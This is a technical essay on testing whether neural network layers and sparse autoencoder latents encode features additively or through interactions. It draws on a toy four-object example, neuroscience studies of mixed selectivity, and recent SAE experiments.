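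A dictionary with one atom per object reconstructs all four objects exactly, with one active latent each, for any $g$. If each latent's encoder direction points at its own object, its dot product is $2 + g^2$ with that object, $-g^2$ with the two objects that share one property with it, and $g^2 - 2$ with the opposite object. A ReLU with no bias therefore activates only the correct latent for every $g$ up to $\sqrt{2}$. An analyst who names the latents and records when they fire gets the same list for the additive code as for the interacting one.

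The difference appears when we compare the four activations:

$$x(+,+) - x(+,-) - x(-,+) + x(-,-) = 4g\,w$$

The contributions of colour and shape cancel, and only the interaction remains. An analyst could calculate the interaction from the SAE's four reconstructions, since the atoms lie in a plane when $g = 0$ and span three dimensions otherwise. But a real SAE's reconstruction error may be larger than the interaction, so using the original activations is safer.

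A dictionary with separate atoms for colour and shape reconstructs only the additive part. At $g = 0.5$, it leaves out 11% of the squared length of each activation. Adding a pair of atoms along $w$ recovers this part but raises L0 from 2 to 3. An interaction in the layer therefore strengthens the SAE's bias toward conjunctions, which is already present at $g = 0$.

### Interaction effects and their noise

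Neuroscientists often look for the interaction one neuron at a time, using a two-way analysis of variance, which compares the effect of each variable, and of their combination, with the neuron's variation across repeated trials. Dang and colleagues classed a neuron as nonlinearly mixed if the interaction was significant at the 5% level, and as linearly mixed if both variables had significant effects but their interaction didn't. In their recordings, 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%) had a significant interaction. About 5% of neurons with no interaction should show a significant one by chance, so the parietal figure alone is not evidence of nonlinear mixing.

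A neuron can be classified as linear because it adds its inputs, or because there were too few trials to detect an interaction. Dang and colleagues required at least six trials per stimulus location, which is not many for detecting a small effect.

A whole population gives more power, but noise needs careful handling. Suppose we average $n$ recordings of each object in a layer with $D$ dimensions, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. (In a language model, the noise is mostly variation in the surrounding text.) The squared length of the estimated contrast is then, on average,

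$$16g^2 + \frac{4D\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 2,304 dimensions, 100 recordings per object and $\sigma = 0.5$, noise adds about 23 to the squared length of the estimated contrast, while an interaction of $g = 0.5$ adds only 4. A purely additive layer would therefore seem to have a large interaction. Two estimates of the contrast from separate recordings avoid this problem when their dot product replaces the squared length. The noise in the two estimates is independent, so it averages out and leaves $16g^2$.

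Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, used a classifier for a similar purpose. Thirteen people viewed eight categories of object while doing one of two tasks. For each pair of categories, the researchers subtracted one category's brain pattern from the other's within each task, then trained a classifier to identify the task from the difference. In the four-object example, the difference between square and triangle is $2v + 2gw$ for blue objects and $2v - 2gw$ for red ones, so a classifier can distinguish the two differences only if $g$ isn't zero. Taylor and Xu found moderate but significant interactions in both main visual pathways.

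They also found that an interaction can reflect different kinds of change. In the ventral areas, the task rotated or shifted the whole arrangement of categories but left their relative similarities intact, while in the dorsal areas it changed those similarities.

Whether a response is additive also depends on how we measure it. If a neuron responds to the four objects with 1, 2, 2 and 4 spikes, the contrast is $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. If we take logarithms to base 2, the responses become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the contrast is 0, so the response is additive on that scale. Rescaling can have a similar effect. Many language models normalise the length of an activation before passing it to each layer, so a code can be additive before that step but not after it.

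Correlation between the variables doesn't bias the contrast, because the contrast compares the average for each object regardless of how common the object is. But it does make the estimate noisier. With 100 examples each of three objects and only four of the fourth, the variance of the contrast is seven times what it would be with 100 of each. If one object never occurs, the contrast can't be calculated. A hidden third variable is a worse problem. If blue squares in the text are usually company logos, a plain additive feature for logos will look like an interaction between blue and square.

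The choice of variables matters even more. Let $m = cs$ record whether an object is one of the pair "blue square or red triangle". Since $s = cm$, an analyst who describes the objects by $c$ and $m$ would write the additive code as

$$x = c\,u + cm\,v$$

and would conclude that it contains a strong interaction. The activations are identical. An interaction test can therefore show that a code isn't additive in the variables the analyst chose, but it can't show that those were the right variables.

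### Dimensionality and generalisation

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, reduced the dependence on named variables by testing every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Their monkeys did a task with eight types of trial, which allows 35 such divisions. Only three of these corresponded to variables the experimenters had named: the hidden context, the reward and the correct action. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear classifier across all 35. Our four objects allow three divisions, by colour, by shape and by $m$, and the last is linearly separable only if $g$ isn't zero.

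Testing every equal split of the conditions is a reasonable way to avoid favouring the experimenter's variables, but the number of tests grows quickly. Sixteen conditions can be split into two groups of eight in 6,435 ways. The tests also cover only the conditions in the experiment, so they can't detect a variable that never changes across them.

Bernardi and colleagues paired this measure with a test of generalisation. For example, one could train a linear classifier to separate squares from triangles using only red objects, and then test it on blue ones. If it succeeds, the layer represents shape in much the same way for both colours. They call such a variable abstract, meaning only that a readout for it transfers to conditions the readout wasn't trained on.

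The four-object example shows how the two tests relate. A classifier trained on red objects learns the direction $v - gw$. A blue square lies $1 - g^2$ from the decision boundary in units of that direction. The classifier therefore works for $g$ below 1, is at chance at $g = 1$, and mislabels blue squares as triangles for $g$ above 1. If noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the expected accuracies are as follows.

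| $g$ | Shape, new red objects | Shape, blue objects | $m$, read along $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 97% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 91% | 84% |
| 1 | Over 99% | 50% | 98% |

At $g = 0.5$ the classifier generalises well even though the code has a substantial interaction, so good generalisation does not prove that a code is additive. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point with a distorted square. They report that in all three brain areas they recorded from, classifiers for several variables generalised to untrained conditions, while a linear classifier could still read many other groupings.

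Failure to generalise is also ambiguous. Taylor and Xu point out that a classifier can fail to generalise even when the code is additive, if the code's directions overlap. Suppose $g = 0$ and the cosine similarity between $u$ and $v$ is $\rho$. The shape classifier trained on red objects then gives the blue square a score of $1 + 2\rho$ and the blue triangle a score of $2\rho - 1$. When $\rho$ exceeds 0.5, both scores are positive and the classifier labels every blue object a square. Accuracy can also fall because the test condition is noisier than the training condition.

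If we measure dimensionality by variance, correlated variables can make it look too low. When colour and shape have a correlation of 0.8, the additive code has nine times as much variance along $u + v$ as along $u - v$, and might appear one-dimensional. Noise can make dimensionality look too high. In a high-dimensional layer, a classifier can separate a small number of recordings in almost any way by fitting their noise, so only its accuracy on held-out recordings is informative.

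These measures are useful because neural codes can differ even when task performance is similar. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded from two monkeys that did the same task equally well. A visual cue told them whether to repeat their last choice or switch. While the cue was visible, a readout for its shape generalised across conditions in one monkey, and a readout for the rule generalised in the other. The researchers then found matching differences in the monkeys' reaction times. The sample of two animals is small, and the link between neural codes and reaction times is a correlation.

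The format can also change with learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) reports that when monkeys were starting to learn which colours signalled which of two contexts, a neuron's preference between contexts for one pair of colours didn't predict its preference for another pair. After learning, the preferences had a correlation of 0.37, and a classifier trained on one set of stimuli worked on the other. Testing more than one pair of colours guards against mistaking a colour code for a context code.

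### Adding an adjective

Tests on SAEs usually start from the latents rather than the activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" adds latents for yellow and leaves the shovel latents active, as it should if latents stand for separate properties.

They first checked that an SAE can behave this way when features simply add. They placed 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions, each present on 20% of inputs at strength 1, and trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. For each pair of features, they compared the latents active when both were present with the union of those active for each alone. The overlap (latents in both sets, divided by latents in either) was typically between 0.8 and 1.

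This toy test is easier than it looks, so passing it is only weak evidence of a correct dictionary. With 100 features, an average training input contained about 20, but the test inputs contained only one or two. An SAE can also score well by using the same few latents for every input, which the researchers acknowledge may explain some good scores from narrow SAEs. In a larger version, up to 5,000 features shared 1,000 dimensions, so up to about 1,000 were active at once. That is far too many for the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues to apply, yet sufficiently wide SAEs still passed.

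The researchers tested public SAEs on eight language models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B. They paired 200 nouns with five adjectives each and inserted them into the sentence "This is a ...", adding one adjective at a time. They recorded which latents were active at the noun and counted those that turned off as the phrase got longer.

Nouns typically lost between 20% and 60% of their original latents. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth, reaching about half in the deeper layers after a single adjective. The first adjective usually removed the most latents.

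For the main Gemma 3 270M results, the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers and found that up to about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in those earlier layers. At the noun itself, around 80% of these previously active latents had inputs close to zero, so they had dropped below their thresholds without being strongly suppressed. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, nearly all the previously active latents had strongly negative inputs.

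Bolik and colleagues tested interference, in which new features happen to cancel part of an old one, by adding to each activation a random combination of up to 2,000 atoms, scaled to the activation's length. In some layers this removed a similar share of latents, but it didn't reproduce the increase with depth. They also doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern as other types. That comparison is weak because only the Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma models. The TopK SAEs for GPT-2 also keep a fixed number of latents active, so each latent gained means another is lost, whatever the layer represents.

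A more ordinary explanation is that the noun's context changed. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows "a", while in "This is a yellow shovel" it follows an adjective and sits one position later. Latents for grammar and position should therefore switch off, which would help explain why the first adjective matters most.

Four phrases would give a better test than two. In "yellow shovel", "yellow hat", "old shovel" and "old hat", the noun always follows one adjective, so the interaction contrast removes the effects of position and grammar that all four share. Researchers could calculate this contrast on both the raw activations and the latents. If the activations were additive but the latents weren't, the interaction would come from the SAE. If neither were additive, the layer would contain an interaction between those words. The lost latents alone can't distinguish these cases, because they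 would also occur if the layer were additive and the SAE had conjunction latents.

### Removing subsets of latents

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) studied how latents affect the model's output. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They removed the contributions of a random subset of these latents from the activation, left everything else in place (including the SAE's reconstruction error), and ran the rest of the model. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets and recorded one number each time, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form.

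They then fitted an additive model to 256 of the results, with a constant and one effect per latent, and used it to predict the other 128. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{variance left by the additive fit}}{\text{total variance across subsets}}$$

Across six kinds of behaviour in three models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Additive effects therefore explained at least 91.8% of the variance for a typical prompt in each of the 18 settings.

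An additive fit can leave a small residual even when the interaction is large. If the output is 1 only when two latents are both present, an additive fit still explains two thirds of the variance, so the residual is only 0.33. If each latent adds 1 by itself and the two together add a further 1, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 3, and the residual is just 0.053, although the interaction is as large as either latent's own effect.

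Adding a term for every pair of latents improved the predictions in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain was much larger when the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 combinations of 16 published directions across layers 12 to 30. For accuracy on 1,400 exam questions, the rank correlation rose from 0.587 with the additive model to 0.779 with the pairwise model. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained. At least for these directions, individual steering effects evidently predict their combined effect poorly.

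To test whether the choice of latents mattered, the researchers rotated the 16 contributions into other sets of 16 that span the same subspace and have the same sum. The control is well matched because random subsets of either set produce perturbations with the same mean and covariance. The SAE's own latents had a lower median residual than the rotated sets in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the medians were 0.022 and 0.120, but in one setting they were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

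The SAE's directions are clearly not arbitrary. But a random rotation mixes all 16 latents, so it is a weak baseline for a dictionary of conjunctions. Testing whether "blue square" is a better unit than "blue" and "square" would require directly comparing a dictionary of conjunctions with a dictionary of separate attributes.

### Interactions that arise later

Ma and colleagues also prove that the residual is exactly zero if everything after the layer is linear. This limits what the test can reveal about the layer's code. Removing latents only subtracts vectors from the activation, so the intervention is additive by construction, and any interaction in the output must come from later computation.

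The four-object example shows that additivity in a layer doesn't determine whether the effects of removing its contributions add. At $g = 1$, the layer contains a strong interaction between colour and shape, but if later layers add up what they read along $u$, $v$ and $w$, removing the contributions along these directions in any combination has additive effects. At $g = 0$, the layer is additive, but if a later neuron fires only for blue squares, the effects of removing colour and shape don't add.

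Some other results also point to later computation. Residuals fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons, and in eight of nine for the random rotations too. An intervention near the end of the model has less nonlinear computation ahead of it. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual dropped in eight of nine settings, as we would expect if smaller changes keep later layers closer to linear.

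An experimenter needs to change "blue" and "blue square" separately to find out which one later layers use. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Showing that a classifier can detect a property in the activations supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an intervention with a measured change in behaviour.

If $g$ is above zero, the most direct intervention is to reverse only the $w$ component of a blue square's activation. Anything that reads the interaction will respond, but later layers that read colour along $u$ or shape along $v$ won't. The experimenter can then reverse the $u$ component and check whether outputs that depend on colour change by the same amount for squares and triangles.

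With $g = 0$ there is no separate component to reverse, so the experimenter has to use intermediate values, as in the earlier comparison of two imagined networks. If shape stays halfway between its two values while colour moves from red to blue, the blueness output rises steadily in a network that reads colour directly. In a network with one unit per object, it stays at zero until colour is halfway.

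In a real model, a bend like this could have many causes, because attention, normalisation and the final conversion of scores into probabilities are all nonlinear. The test is more specific if the experimenter changes the colour at the layer while holding a suspected blue-square unit in a later layer at its original value. If the model uses colour through that unit, the change should lose its effect for squares and keep it for triangles. If the model uses colour separately, holding the unit fixed should make little difference for either shape. This requires a good candidate unit, and the model may have several that do the same job.

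### Modelling interactions explicitly

If layers do contain interaction terms, an alternative to testing for them is to build them into the SAE. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks store two kinds of information in the same activations: which features are present, and how they combine. His architecture adds to an ordinary SAE a linear correction and a correction based on products of latents, $f_i f_j$. With 50,000 latents there are 1.25 billion pairs, so he doesn't give each its own weight. Each latent $i$ gets a list $p_i$ of 300 learned numbers, and the sum over all pairs reduces to

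$$\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,f_i f_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i p_i f_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (p_i f_i)^2\Big]$$

with products and squares taken entry by entry. The approach is called a factorisation machine.

In the four-object example, it could reconstruct the tetrahedron exactly from separate latents for colour and shape, with their products supplying the part along $w$. An ordinary SAE needs either conjunction latents or an additional latent for the interaction. But nothing in the training objective makes the SAE use separate latents and their products instead of conjunction latents.

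Claflin tested the design on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. He first trained an SAE, then trained the corrections to predict its errors. The corrections reduced the error by 23.4%, but the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%. When he trained the SAE and the corrections together, the error was 41.3% lower than for the SAE alone.

Most of this improvement can't be evidence of interactions. A decoder already computes a weighted sum of latents, so a linear correction computed from the same active latents is equivalent to changing the SAE's atoms. The gain may instead reflect a weak baseline. In the first experiment, the comparison SAE could use only its 250 most active latents, and its error was much higher than that of the same kind of SAE without the limit.

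The effect on the model's predictions is more informative. Claflin replaced the layer's activity with each reconstruction and measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones. In the jointly trained version, the linear correction alone reduced this error by 50.9% and the products alone by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, one percentage point more than the linear correction alone. The products may capture something real, but most of it overlaps with the linear correction.

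He also looked for interactions in behaviour, using text that was either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. He trained a second SAE on the pathway that handles the products and picked the latent that responded most strongly to the four conditions. He then fixed that latent at various levels and measured the model's scores for four groups of words. The interaction between formality and emotion was significant ($F = 5.06$, $p = 0.027$). This is modest support from a single latent chosen out of 7,500, and the $p$-value was about the same when he set the latent to zero. Because he measured the effect at the output, the interaction could also have arisen in the layers after the intervention, as in the experiments that remove subsets of latents.

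A more decisive test would use synthetic activations with a known $g$ and check whether the product terms recover the interaction while the latents represent colour and shape separately. On real activations, the natural comparison is an SAE with the same linear correction, number of active latents and number of parameters, but no products. Ma and colleagues mention a related design, polynomial SAEs, which add product terms to the decoder. The same comparison would be useful for those.
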